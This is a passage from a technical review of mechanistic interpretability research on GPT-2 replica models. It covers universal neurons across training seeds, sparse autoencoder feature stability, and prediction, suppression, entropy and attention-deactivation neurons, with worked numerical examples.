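| GPT-2 medium (Arwen) | 98,304 | 1,253 | 1.27% |
| Pythia-160M | 36,864 | about 460 | 1.26% |

For GPT-2 medium, the paper gives the share as 1.23%, but 1,253 out of 98,304 is 1.27%. The published version has the same mismatch, which is too small to affect any conclusion.

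Arwen has fewer universal neurons than Alias in absolute terms too, even though it has 2.7 times as many neurons.

In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, a second group (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) also found a fairly high rate in the small replicas. They compared Alias with each of the other four small runs after 300,000 steps, using 5 million tokens of the Pile. On average, 5.7% of neurons passed the 0.5 threshold. This rate isn't directly comparable with 4.16%, because they scored each comparison run separately instead of averaging the four first, and because the models hadn't finished training.

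A neuron with a good match in one run usually has one in the others. For each neuron in Arwen, Gurnee and colleagues measured the correlation with its match in each comparison run, then subtracted the lowest from the highest. The difference averaged 0.049 for all neurons and 0.105 for universal ones.

An average gap of 0.049 still allows up to 9.8% of neurons to have a gap of 0.5 or more, nearly eight times the share of universal neurons. Such neurons would have a strong counterpart in some runs and none in others. Gurnee and colleagues also plotted the gap for each neuron and saw relatively little variation, so the true share is probably much lower. A count of the neurons that recur in two or three of the five runs would still be useful, because a feature that appears with half of all seeds is not a fluke even though it isn't universal.

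A neuron in Arwen and its best match in the other run also tend to be at similar depths. The search covered all 24 layers without favoring any, so this is independent evidence that the matches are real. It also suggests that searching only neighbouring layers could save compute in larger models.

### How universal neurons differ from the rest

Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons typically have larger input and output weights than other neurons in their layer. Because weight decay shrinks weights during training, large weights suggest that the neuron does something useful enough for training to keep restoring them.

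Universal neurons also tend to have a large negative input bias, the entry of b_in that the layer adds before applying the GeLU. This bias keeps the GeLU's input below zero on most tokens, so the neuron's output is close to zero. On a few tokens the input is strongly positive and the neuron is very active.

The distribution of these sums shows the same pattern. For most non-universal neurons it looks roughly normal, with a skew (lopsidedness) of about 0 and a kurtosis (weight in the extremes) of about 3. Both numbers are very high for universal neurons.

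Few of the neurons that are active on most tokens have close counterparts in other runs. These neurons are mostly in the first quarter of the layers. Their input and output weights point in nearly opposite directions, which the researchers report but don't claim to understand.

A neuron that responds to only one thing should activate rarely but strongly. Researchers call such a neuron monosemantic, and one that responds to several unrelated things polysemantic. Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons why universal neurons should usually be monosemantic. First, earlier work on toy models found that the most important features each get their own neuron, and the same features should be important in models trained on the same text. Second, a polysemantic neuron is unlikely to recur in another run, because that run would have to combine the same unrelated features in one neuron.

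To illustrate the second reason, suppose there are 10,000 features and each neuron in GPT-2 small responds to three of them, chosen at random. There are about 167 billion possible sets of three, so the chance that any of the 36,864 neurons in another run responds to the same three as a given neuron is about 1 in 4.5 million. If each neuron responded to a single random feature, the chance of a match would be over 97%.

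However, the link between rare activation and universality may be partly due to how universality is measured. A Pearson correlation gives most weight to extreme values. If two neurons both reach an activation of 5 on the same one token in a thousand, and otherwise vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05, their correlation is 0.91, even though their activations are unrelated on 99.9% of tokens. Two neurons that vary more evenly have to match on much more of the text to score as high. A universal neuron could also respond to a few rarer things that its counterparts ignore, and this would barely lower the correlation.

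### Threshold, matching and test text

Gurnee and colleagues write that no principled threshold exists for calling a neuron universal. In Nandan and colleagues' results for the small replicas after 300,000 steps, 11.3% of neurons were universal at a threshold of 0.4, 5.7% at 0.5 and 2.4% at 0.6. A statement like "4% of neurons are universal" therefore means little without its threshold. Comparisons between models are more reliable if the threshold is the same. Arwen and Pythia-160M have almost identical distributions of excess correlation, and Alias's distribution differs from both, so its high rate isn't just a result of setting the threshold at 0.5.

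The method also lets several neurons share a counterpart. If Alias had ten neurons for the word "an" and Battlestar had three, all ten could count as universal by matching the same three. One-to-one matching would leave at least seven of the ten without a counterpart. This matters because many universal neurons come in groups that look like duplicates. Gurnee and colleagues compared the neurons' weights and found very few exact copies. They suspect that such neurons agree on a common feature but differ on rarer ones, or that they compute the same feature with different errors and the model benefits from averaging the results.

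A one-to-one count would be closer to the number of distinct things that recur, while the existing count is closer to the share of the model's neurons with an equivalent in another run. Both are reasonable, but their totals could be quite different.

Using a single reference run also adds some uncertainty. Arwen could be an unusual run, since Stanford CRFM suspected structural flaws in some runs and didn't say which. If so, its neurons would have fewer counterparts than those of a typical medium replica. Using each of the five runs as the reference in turn would show how much the count varies.

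The choice of test text could also have raised or lowered the correlations. The replicas trained on OpenWebText, but the activations come from the Pile, which contains large amounts of computer code, scientific papers and other material scarce in OpenWebText. Neurons that respond similarly across runs on ordinary web pages may behave erratically on text unlike anything in training, which would lower the correlations. Or broad differences between code and prose may make many neurons' activations rise and fall together, which would raise the correlations with mixtures as well as with neurons. The Pile labels each document by its source, so researchers could calculate the counts separately for web pages, code and papers, or repeat the analysis on OpenWebText.

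### Do larger models have fewer universal neurons?

Gurnee and colleagues suggest this as one explanation for the drop from 4.16% in GPT-2 small to about 1.3% in GPT-2 medium. They cite another study in which larger models had fewer neurons with good descriptions in plain language. But they leave the question open because they had replicas in only two sizes.

Pythia-160M doesn't fit this explanation. It has the same dimensions as GPT-2 small, with 12 layers of 3,072 neurons each and a residual stream of 768 numbers, but its rate is less than a third of GPT-2 small's. Evidently, something other than size can change the rate by as much as the step from GPT-2 small to medium does, and many factors could be responsible.

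| | GPT-2 small replicas | Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | OpenWebText | the Pile |
| Length of training | probably about 210 billion tokens, mostly repeats | about 300 billion tokens, few repeats |
| Match between training and test text | different collections | same collection |
| Dropout | 0.1 | none |
| Matrices for embedding and unembedding | one, shared | two, separate |
| Token positions | a learned vector for each position | rotation of a quarter of the entries in queries and keys |
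| Longest input | 1,024 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
| Attention and feed-forward parts | one after the other | side by side |
| Layer scaling | yes | no |

The vocabularies differ too, and the two models use very slightly different formulas for the GeLU. Gurnee and colleagues also list the replicas as FP32 and Pythia as FP16, but that probably isn't a difference in training, because the replicas trained mostly in FP16.

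Size could still have an effect alongside these differences. Perhaps Pythia's recipe gives a lower rate at every size, and a larger Pythia would have a lower rate still. PolyPythias used one recipe for all its sizes, so comparing them would isolate the effect of size without new training. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) already used these runs for a similar purpose, following attention heads through all nine of the new runs of the smallest model. If the share of universal neurons fell steadily from 14 million to 410 million parameters, the size explanation would be much more plausible.

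Comparing the small and medium replicas does not cleanly isolate the effect of size. The medium ones may have trained at a lower learning rate, and layer scaling divides their attention scores by up to 24, compared with up to 12 in the small ones.

The easiest way to investigate why Alias and Pythia-160M differ would be to run both on the same two sets of text, OpenWebText and the Pile. If each model has more universal neurons on the kind of text it was trained on, the present comparison favors Pythia and the real gap is wider than it looks. It would also be easy to match neurons one-to-one, which would keep near-duplicates from inflating the count. Near-duplicates may account for some of GPT-2 small's lead, because it has more neurons with similar weights than the other two models.

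Testing the remaining differences would take new training runs that change one thing at a time, for example GPT-2 small without dropout, or trained on the Pile. Each variant would need at least two seeds, because recurrence can only be measured between runs. Dropout is a plausible cause, though it doesn't directly force the model to keep spare copies of a neuron, because the replicas apply it to the output of the feed-forward part rather than to the neurons.

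### Are neurons the right thing to count?

A feature can be spread over several neurons. Suppose a feature raises the activation of neurons 1 and 2 in Alias, but in Battlestar it is spread over neurons 7, 8 and 9, which all respond to other things too. Both runs have the feature, but no neuron in one matches any in the other. Gurnee and colleagues accept this objection. They treat their low counts as further evidence that individual neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most of what a model does, and suggest repeating the study with features from sparse autoencoders.

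A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a finished language model. It turns an activation vector h into a much longer list z, most of whose entries are zero, and then rebuilds h from that list:

z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Training makes ĥ as close as possible to h while keeping z sparse. Each entry of z is a feature, and its column of W_dec is the direction the feature adds to ĥ. Autoencoders enforce sparsity in several ways. A ReLU autoencoder sets negative entries to zero and its training loss penalizes large ones, while a TopK autoencoder keeps only the k largest entries.

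In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) used these features to compare Pythia-160M with Mamba, a model of similar size that has no attention heads. They trained autoencoders with 24,576 features after every layer of both models. They ran 1 million tokens of OpenWebText through the models and found the best match for each Pythia feature by Pearson correlation, much as Gurnee and colleagues had done for neurons. The best matches averaged 0.74, compared with 0.76 between Pythia-160M and a second Pythia run with another seed. The same test on the neurons of Pythia and the corresponding units of Mamba found almost no similarity.

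Autoencoder features therefore seem to recur much more than neurons, although their average correlation of 0.76 has no baseline subtracted and so can't be compared with an excess correlation of 0.5. Wang and colleagues noticed that the features with matches close to 1 were mostly very simple and responded to a single token. One would expect two language models to both represent which token they had just received. The best matches for more complex features usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, sometimes because two features shared a theme but responded most strongly to different examples of it.

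Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether matched features also have the same relations to one another. They paired features from two models by correlation, discarded pairs that responded mainly to things like punctuation or had no top token in common, and kept only one-to-one pairs. They then compared the geometry of the two sets of feature directions. For middle layers of the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models, the similarity score was 0.70, against 0.009 when they paired the features at random. This is good evidence that some groups of features are arranged similarly in different models. The score doesn't measure how often features recur, because it covers only the pairs that survived the filters, typically about 20%.

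### The autoencoder has a seed too

An autoencoder also starts from random weights, so a feature may fail to recur because the autoencoder changed rather than the language model. Wang and colleagues checked this by training a second set of autoencoders on the same Pythia model. The best matches averaged 0.81, where 1 would be perfect recurrence. The average between two Pythia runs was 0.76, so most of the shortfall from 1 already appears when the language model stays the same.

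In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK autoencoders on the sixth feed-forward layer of Pythia-160M. Both saw the same data in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. Paulo and Belrose matched features between the two autoencoders with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They did this once using the features' input weights and once using their output directions. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

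Only 42% of the 32,768 features were shared, and 30% in a larger autoencoder for Llama 3 8B. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine autoencoders for the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in any one autoencoder appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these were easy to interpret, so a feature's interpretability doesn't show that it will recur. Pairing features one-to-one gave nearly the same results as taking each feature's best match, but this may not hold for neurons, which have many near-duplicates.

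*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study of GPT-2, found less extreme instability. The researchers trained 96 TopK autoencoders on the residual stream at layer 7, each with 16,384 features. For each feature in one autoencoder, they counted how many of the other 95 had a feature with a similar output direction. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other autoencoders, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. This test is more lenient than Paulo and Belrose's because it ignores the input weights.

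Stability also depends on the type of autoencoder. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison, ReLU autoencoders had almost no unstable features, but they rebuilt the activations less accurately than TopK autoencoders of similar sparsity. Paulo and Belrose had also found ReLU autoencoders to be more stable. More training improved stability up to a point, but about 8% of the features in Gerasimov and colleagues' TopK autoencoders were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

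The unstable features' individual directions differ from one autoencoder to the next, but together they cover much the same region of the activation space, so they aren't simply noise. Any two non-parallel directions in a plane can describe every point on it, so two autoencoders can describe the same plane with different pairs. To test this idea, Gerasimov and colleagues generated artificial data from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Those 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, while the other 80 reappeared almost every time. This shows that the mechanism can produce unstable features, but it doesn't establish that it produces all of them in GPT-2.

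Stable features also matter more to the model's predictions. Removing some of them did much more damage than removing four times as many unstable ones. The researchers chose this ratio because unstable features are active less often.

As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few of the features were stable, but automatic descriptions of them could still score well. The replicas' untrained checkpoints would allow a similar control for neurons.

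Accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee recurrence either. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of data with others trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B, training on 5 million tokens gave nearly the same reconstruction quality as training on 500 million, but only 2% of features passed the same kind of test as Paulo and Belrose's. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. In two of the three matched pairs shown as examples, the feature has the same index in both autoencoders, which would be very unlikely if they had started from different random weights. They apparently shared a starting point, so autoencoders with different seeds would probably agree even less.

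This makes it harder to repeat Gurnee and colleagues' study with autoencoder features. A researcher who trained one autoencoder on each small replica and found that half the features recurred couldn't tell how much of the difference came from GPT-2's seed. Measuring that would take several autoencoders per replica. Training three on each of the five small replicas would give 15 pairs of autoencoders from the same replica and 90 pairs from different ones. If the features agreed about as well in both groups, GPT-2's seed would make little difference to them.

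The comparison would have to use activations, as Wang and colleagues' did. Cosine similarity between output directions works for two autoencoders trained on the same model, but each replica has its own residual stream, so the same direction can mean different things in different replicas. There seems to be no published study of this kind on the replicas. Wang and colleagues' figures of 0.81 and 0.76 suggest that the language model's seed would add only a little to the disagreement, but the figures come from a single extra Pythia run.

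## What do the recurring neurons do?

Many of the recurring neurons respond to something simple, such as a particular word, letter, position or topic. Others are easier to understand by their effects. They make certain tokens more or less likely, change how confident the model is, or make attention heads less active. Gurnee and colleagues observed the effect on tokens in all five medium replicas. They tested the effect on confidence in only one replica of each size, and the effect on attention heads in a single medium replica.

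### Labelling the neurons

Gurnee and colleagues inspected many of Arwen's universal neurons by hand, then wrote several hundred automated tests to classify the neurons. Each test gives every token in a text a yes-or-no label, such as whether it contains a digit or is all capitals. spaCy, a program that analyses grammar, supplied further labels, such as whether a word is plural.

A neuron's score on a test is the share of the variation in its activation that the label accounts for:

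R = 1 − [(1 − β) σ²(v | y = 0) + β σ²(v | y = 1)] / σ²(v)

Here v is the activation, y is the label (1 for yes and 0 for no), β is the share of tokens labeled yes, and σ² is the variance. Suppose that 1% of tokens are "an" and that a neuron's activation on them averages 4, with a variance of 1. On all other tokens it averages 0, with a variance of 0.01. The overall variance is 0.178, but the average variance within the two groups is 0.020, so R = 1 − 0.020/0.178 = 0.89. A label unrelated to the neuron would score about 0.

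A neuron that scores poorly on every test may still have a clear meaning that nobody wrote a test for. This is a particular problem with topics, which are hard to define by rules. Gurnee and colleagues tested for topics using the Pile's source labels and a set of topics they named by hand. They expect that many interpretable neurons remain undiscovered.

### What the neurons respond to

| Family | Example of what a neuron responds to | Usual layers, counted from 0 |
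|---|---|---|
| Single-token | the token "an" | 0–1 |
| Previous-token | a comma in the token before | 4–6 |
| Position | how far into the text a token is | 0–2 |
| Syntax | negation | spread throughout |
| Topic | places in Canada | none reported |

Single-token neurons are the most common kind. The vector for a token already identifies it, but Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these neurons add information the vector lacks. For example, the token "an" can be a whole word, the start of "anagram" or the middle of "gigantism", and neurons for the same token sometimes respond differently to these uses.

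Alphabet neurons are a type of single-token neuron. Each responds most strongly to one letter standing alone and less strongly to tokens that begin with it. Arwen has universal alphabet neurons for 18 of the 26 letters.

The researchers found the first previous-token neuron by chance. They then reran the single-token tests with every label moved one token along, and found many more. The feed-forward part handles each position separately, so these neurons must get their information from attention heads that look one token back. Later layers can therefore get information about the previous token by several routes. If a researcher removes one route and the model still works, the model may still have been using that route.

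Position neurons are also a little surprising, because GPT-2 already adds a learned vector for each position at the start. Some topic neurons respond to text about Japan, Latin America or medicine, and many respond to any text that isn't in English.

Most of the labelled examples come from Arwen, although the position neurons shown are from Alias. A universal neuron's activations closely track those of its counterparts in the other four runs, so the counterparts probably respond to the same thing. Gurnee and colleagues did not report separate labels for the counterparts.

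### Why are there so many near-duplicates?

Groups of near-duplicate universal neurons can be large. Gurnee and colleagues counted 105 neurons just for the marker at the start of a text. This duplication looks wasteful, since one neuron with larger output weights could have the same effect as several.

Weight decay may favor spreading a function over several neurons. If two neurons each have half the output weights of a single neuron, their combined effect is the same, but the sum of their squared output weights is half as large, because 2 × (½)² = ½. The total reduction is smaller because the second neuron needs its own input weights, and weight decay applies to those too.

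Weight decay should have removed most duplicates that were useful only earlier in training, though some might remain. With Mistral's settings for the small models, weight decay alone would shrink the weights of a neuron that became useless halfway through training to about 5% of their size by the end. Universal neurons tend to have unusually large weights, so few of them can have become useless, unless that happened late in training.

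Gurnee and colleagues favor two other explanations. The duplicates may differ on rarer features, as the neurons for "an" partly do, or their errors may average out. Averaging helps more when the errors are more independent. If ten neurons have independent errors, the error of their average has a tenth of the variance of a single neuron's error. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, it has 55% of that variance.

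Removing neurons would be a more direct test. Nandan and colleagues found that removing universal neurons as a group does more damage than removing other neurons, but left tests of separate families to future work. If removing any one of the "an" neurons did little harm but removing all of them did a lot, that would mean they back each other up.

### Prediction and suppression neurons

The 50,257 numbers that go into GPT-2's final softmax are the logits. Multiplying the unembedding matrix W_U by a neuron's output weights w_out gives one number for each token:

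c = W_U w_out

Ignoring the final normalisation, c is what one unit of the neuron's activation adds directly to each logit. It excludes any effect the neuron has through later layers.

A prediction neuron raises the logits of a group of related tokens and leaves most others alone. For example, one neuron in Arwen promotes whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are usually years. A suppression neuron lowers the logits of such a group, such as all tokens that contain an opening parenthesis. A partition neuron splits the vocabulary in two, for example by raising the logits of tokens that begin with a space and lowering the logits of those that don't.

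Gurnee and colleagues found these neurons automatically from the shape of the distribution of c. For each token, let z be the entry of c minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation. The skew is the average of z³, and the kurtosis is the average of z⁴. Some invented cases show how this works:

| Effect on the 50,257 logits | Skew | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| Raises 300 by 1, leaves the rest | 13 | 166 |
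| Lowers 300 by 1, leaves the rest | −13 | 166 |
| Raises half by 1, lowers half by 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Normally distributed | 0 | 3 |

High kurtosis thus indicates that a neuron singles out a small group of tokens, and the sign of the skew tells whether it promotes or suppresses them. Partition neurons stand out by their high variance instead. (The researchers used the cosine similarity between w_out and each unembedding vector, which keeps the length of the vectors from influencing the result.)

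They calculated these statistics for every neuron in all five medium replicas. In each run, prediction neurons became more common from about the middle layer onwards, until suppression neurons abruptly outnumbered them near the end. The curves for the five seeds were very similar. Unlike the 1.3% figure for Arwen, this similarity concerns how many neurons of each kind a layer has and doesn't require individual neurons to match.

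Gurnee and colleagues found largely the same pattern in five Pythia models, which don't have a shared embedding matrix like GPT-2's, so that matrix probably isn't the cause. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) extended the result to 11 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Phi families. Prediction neurons peaked about 85% of the way through the layers, and suppression neurons outnumbered them in the last few layers. The density of these neurons varies a lot between families and is five to eight times as high in the Phi models as in GPT-2.

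In models that run the same block of layers several times, the two kinds of neuron are mostly in the final layers, which run only once. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports one exception, Ouro, which has them in the repeated block.

Suppression neurons are most active when the tokens they suppress are likely. For example, a neuron that lowers the probability of years is active far more often when the next token is a year. Gurnee and colleagues think such neurons respond when a year is plausible but not certain.

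Suppression can improve the model's predictions. Suppose that after "She was born in", the earlier layers give years a combined probability of 90%, but a year follows in only 70% of such texts. A suppression neuron that lowers every year's logit by 1.35 brings the probability down to 70%. The average loss for predicting whether a year comes next then falls from 0.76 to 0.61, even though the loss rises when a year does follow.

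Many prediction and suppression neurons affect the same tokens, so Gurnee and colleagues suggested that the model pools their separate estimates. Lad and colleagues tested this on texts, half of which continued with a token ending in "-ing". They trained simple classifiers to detect that half from the activations of 32 prediction and suppression neurons. Every classifier that used several of the best neurons beat every classifier that used one. This fits pooling, but several neurons would also beat one if each picked up a different clue.

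The labels are less reliable in many newer models. In GPT-2, a neuron's activation never falls below about −0.17, so it can hardly do the opposite of what its output weights suggest. Models such as Llama and OLMo have gated neurons, which multiply two values computed from the residual stream and can have strongly negative activations. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) describes a neuron in OLMo-7B that promotes "when" if its activation is negative and suppresses it if positive. It isn't possible to tell from the output weights alone whether such a neuron predicts or suppresses.

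### Entropy neurons

Entropy, H = −Σ p ln p, measures the uncertainty in a model's next-token prediction. It is zero if one token has all the probability and highest if all tokens are equally likely.

Gurnee and colleagues looked at the neurons with the largest weights in Arwen, expecting them to be important. Most only responded to the marker at the start of a text. But neuron 945 in the last layer, L23.945, seemed to do almost nothing. Although it had the 15th-largest weights in the model, its effect on the logits varied less across the vocabulary than any other neuron's, and adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged.

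It works through the final normalisation, which divides the residual-stream vector x by its standard deviation:

LayerNorm(x) = (x − mean(x)) / √(var(x) + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A neuron that adds a large vector in a direction the unembedding ignores makes the divisor larger, and this shrinks all the logits.

Suppose the part of x that matters to the unembedding has length 3 and produces logits of 4, 2 and 0 for three tokens. An entropy neuron adds a vector of length 4 at right angles to it. The total length is √(3² + 4²) = 5, and normalising shrinks the logits to three-fifths of their size.

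| | Logits | Probabilities | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the neuron | 4, 2, 0 | 86.7%, 11.7%, 1.6% | 0.44 |
| With the neuron | 2.4, 1.2, 0 | 71.8%, 21.6%, 6.5% | 0.75 |

The tokens keep their probability ranking, but the model becomes less confident. Raising the temperature, a setting that controls how random generated text is, has the same effect.

To test this, Gurnee and colleagues fixed L23.945's activation at a series of values and did the same with 20 random neurons from the last two layers. As they raised L23.945's activation, the divisor and the entropy rose sharply, while the rank of the correct token barely changed. The loss went up or down depending on whether the model had been too confident or not confident enough. The 20 random neurons had much weaker effects. They were a weak comparison for the change in the divisor, though, because the researchers had excluded neurons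 with the largest weights.

A neuron one layer earlier, L22.2882, does the reverse. Its output weights point in roughly the opposite direction (a cosine similarity of −0.886), so it cancels part of what is already in the ignored direction. In the example, removing 2 of the 4 units in that direction would reduce the total length from 5 to 3.6 and make all the logits 39% larger. Raising this neuron's activation lowered the entropy.

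Gurnee and colleagues found an even stronger opposing pair in Alias, but they did not report on the other eight replicas. Finding candidates in those would be easy because it requires only the weights. Their experiment also fixed the neurons' activations, so it does not show what the neurons do on ordinary text without that intervention. In some cases, raising the entropy neuron's activation even lowered the entropy.

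Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, explained much of this, mostly by studying OpenAI's GPT-2 small. They split the 768-dimensional residual stream into perpendicular directions and ranked these by how strongly the unembedding responds to them. The lowest-ranked dozen or so directions have almost no effect on the logits, and the entropy neurons write almost entirely into those.

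They also measured how much of each neuron's effect depends on the final normalisation. They replaced its activation with its average and recorded the change in loss, first normally (T) and then with the divisor held fixed (D). The share of the effect that runs through the divisor is

1 − D/T.

Entropy neurons are widespread, but Gurnee and colleagues' mechanism doesn't explain their effect equally well in every model. It explains about 80% of the effect in GPT-2 small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30–40% in Pythia and Gemma.

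Dropout may be one reason for the difference. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia-160M and found that the one trained with dropout had weaker directions at the bottom of the ranking, which are the directions entropy neurons act through. The replicas were also trained with dropout, so their entropy neurons may be more pronounced than they would have been without it.

On ordinary text, the strongest entropy neuron in GPT-2 small hedges the model's predictions. It slightly raises the loss when the model is right and prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong. It is especially active on repeated text, where GPT-2's predictions tend to be very confident. When Stolfo and colleagues repeated a 100-token passage and kept the neuron's activation from rising above its earlier average, the entropy on the second copy fell by up to 70%. For repeated phrases in real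 web text, it fell by up to 20%. Disabling one induction head sharply reduced the neuron's activation, so the head probably helps trigger the hedging.

The same study describes another kind of confidence neuron, which moves the predictions towards or away from each token's overall frequency in text. These token-frequency neurons change the logits directly, without relying on the normalisation. In GPT-2 small, they seem to matter less than entropy neurons.

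The strongest confirmation of the normalisation mechanism comes from removing the normalisation. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, replaced its changing divisor with a constant in OpenAI's GPT-2 models, one place at a time, and fine-tuned the models to adapt. Holding any of the top three entropy neurons at its average activation raised the loss in the original GPT-2 medium but had no effect in the altered model. The altered model was also overconfident, with an average entropy of 2.53 instead of 2.86. Fine-tuning alone weakened the neurons' effect somewhat, but the effect disappeared completely only without the normalisation.

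In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) tested whether entropy neurons also restrain copying from the prompt. They used prompts like "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of", which a model can complete from the prompt ("Italy"), from memory ("France") or with something else. They then fixed each entropy neuron's activation at its average. In GPT-2 small, 3.3% of the answers that had matched neither the prompt nor memory switched to the prompt's answer, compared with 0.4% for random sets of neurons.

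That is some evidence that the neurons restrain copying, but the effect is small. Only 0.3% of all of GPT-2's answers changed category, and none switched from the answer in memory to the one in the prompt. The neurons also aren't pure confidence controls. The researchers always took the most likely token, so a neuron that changed only the confidence could not have switched any answers.

Tighidet and colleagues also corrected the usual method for finding entropy neurons. In Llama-3-8B, the neurons that write into the ignored directions have smaller output weights than other neurons, so a search for large weights would miss them.

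Entropy neurons don't seem to explain why chat models differ in confidence from their base models. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons, with very similar weights, before and after post-training. But it compared only the weights, so the neurons' activations could still have changed.

### Attention-deactivation neurons

A head with nothing useful to fetch still has to attend to something, and most of its attention often goes to the first token. Researchers call a token that collects such attention an attention sink.

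This reduces the head's output if the first token contributes little. Let u_j be what a head would add to the residual stream if it attended only to token j. The head's output is the attention-weighted average Σ a_j u_j. Gurnee and colleagues found that in the median head in Arwen, u for the start marker was 19.4 times shorter than the average for other tokens. So as more attention goes to the marker, the output shrinks, while the other tokens keep their relative shares.

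*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) describes the attention left over for the other tokens as a gate. If z_j is the scaled attention score of token j, and the first token is number 0, the gate is

1 − a_0 = 1 / (1 + exp(z_0 − L)), with L = ln Σ_{j≥1} exp(z_j).

If z_0 equals L, half of the attention goes to the first token. Raising z_0 by 3 while L stays the same leaves 4.7% for all the other tokens, so their contribution falls to about a tenth of what it was.

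A neuron in an earlier layer can move this gate by changing the query. To find such neurons, Gurnee and colleagues calculated a score for each neuron and head,

h = w_out · (W_Qᵀ k_0),

where w_out is rescaled to length 1, W_Q is the head's matrix of query weights and k_0 is the key of the start marker. A positive score suggests that the neuron turns the head down, and a negative one that it turns it up. The replicas' layer scaling changes the strength of this effect but not its direction.

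They then tested neuron L4.3594, which had the highest score in its layer for head 0 in layer 5 (L5.H0). At a single token position, they deleted only the neuron's contribution to that head's input. They used tokens from the second half of each text, since very short contexts can give misleading results. Where the neuron had been active, this deletion reduced the head's attention to the start marker and increased the length of its output vector, so the neuron had been suppressing the head's output.

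Gurnee and colleagues show five more pairs of neurons and heads, and three of the neurons act on the same head. All of these results come from Arwen, so it isn't known whether matching neurons control matching heads in the other replicas. The test also measures effects only up to the head's output, so it doesn't show how much the neuron matters to the model's predictions.

Later work supports the idea that the first token acts as an off switch. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) found that the first token's value vector is typically 3 to 10 times shorter than those of other tokens in a range of models. The ratio in Arwen is higher, at 19.4, but it also includes the head's output matrix. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) points out that a head with all its attention on one token can output zero only if that token's value is zero. The researchers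 trained a single head to output nothing for flagged tokens and to reproduce all the others. It learned to use a sink, although it could in principle have made the other tokens' values cancel out.

*Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) reports that one head in Llama 2 7B switches between being active on computer code from GitHub and dormant on Wikipedia articles, and that the model's loss on code depends heavily on this head.

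The vector's direction is also part of the explanation. *Contribution Weights* (2026) reports that the first token's value tends to point against those of meaningful tokens, so it cancels some of their contribution. With the ratio from Arwen and an exactly opposite direction, the output would reach zero when the first token had about 95% of the attention and grow again above that, so full attention to the first token doesn't always give the smallest output.

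Evidence is mixed on whether heads that mostly attend to the first token can be removed without harm. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) found that removing them one at a time had little effect on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, in three models. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) found that in models that also handle sound and video, removing such heads sometimes helped and sometimes hurt, even when they attended to sinks equally often. Both results are possible if some heads are off most of the time but matter when they are active, like the Llama head that is active on code.

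The replicas apparently had almost no training with a start marker, so the off switch must have worked with many different first tokens. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) offers a possible explanation, based on other models. A few entries of the sink token's vector become enormous, and normalisation then makes the vector nearly the same whatever the token was. This gives the heads a fixed key to attend to.

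OpenAI's GPT-2 medium has such a vector. Baroni and colleagues found that the length of the first token's vector jumps from about 500 to 3,600 in layer 3. Most of the sinks survived without this jump. In their version without normalisation, the length stayed between about 300 and 500, and the share of heads that gave the first token at least 30% of their attention fell only from 55.3% to 45.3%.

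## What do the saved checkpoints show about how recurring neurons develop?

Most of the small replicas' universal neurons are already present a quarter of the way through training, and most of those remain universal. It is still unknown when they first appear. Nandan and colleagues' study seems to be the only one that follows them over time, and it starts at step 100,000, although Stanford saved 308 earlier checkpoints of each run.

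### From step 100,000 to step 300,000

Nandan and colleagues counted universal neurons at three points in training, each time by comparing Alias with the other four small replicas. The last column below is based on the assumption that the replicas followed Mistral's settings file for GPT-2 small.

| Step | Universal neurons | Number out of 36,864 | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 4.74% | about 1,750 | 0.00045 |
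| 200,000 | 5.56% | about 2,050 | 0.00030 |
| 300,000 | 5.71% | about 2,100 | 0.00015 |

The share rose by 0.82 percentage points over the first interval and by only 0.15 over the second. The second rise is about 55 neurons, which could easily be within the variation between comparison runs.

Some slowdown is expected, because a lower learning rate means smaller changes to the weights. The sum of the learning rates over all steps in the second interval is about 60% of the sum in the first. The rise in universal neurons in the second interval was only 18% as large as in the first, so the growth seems to have slowed for other reasons too.

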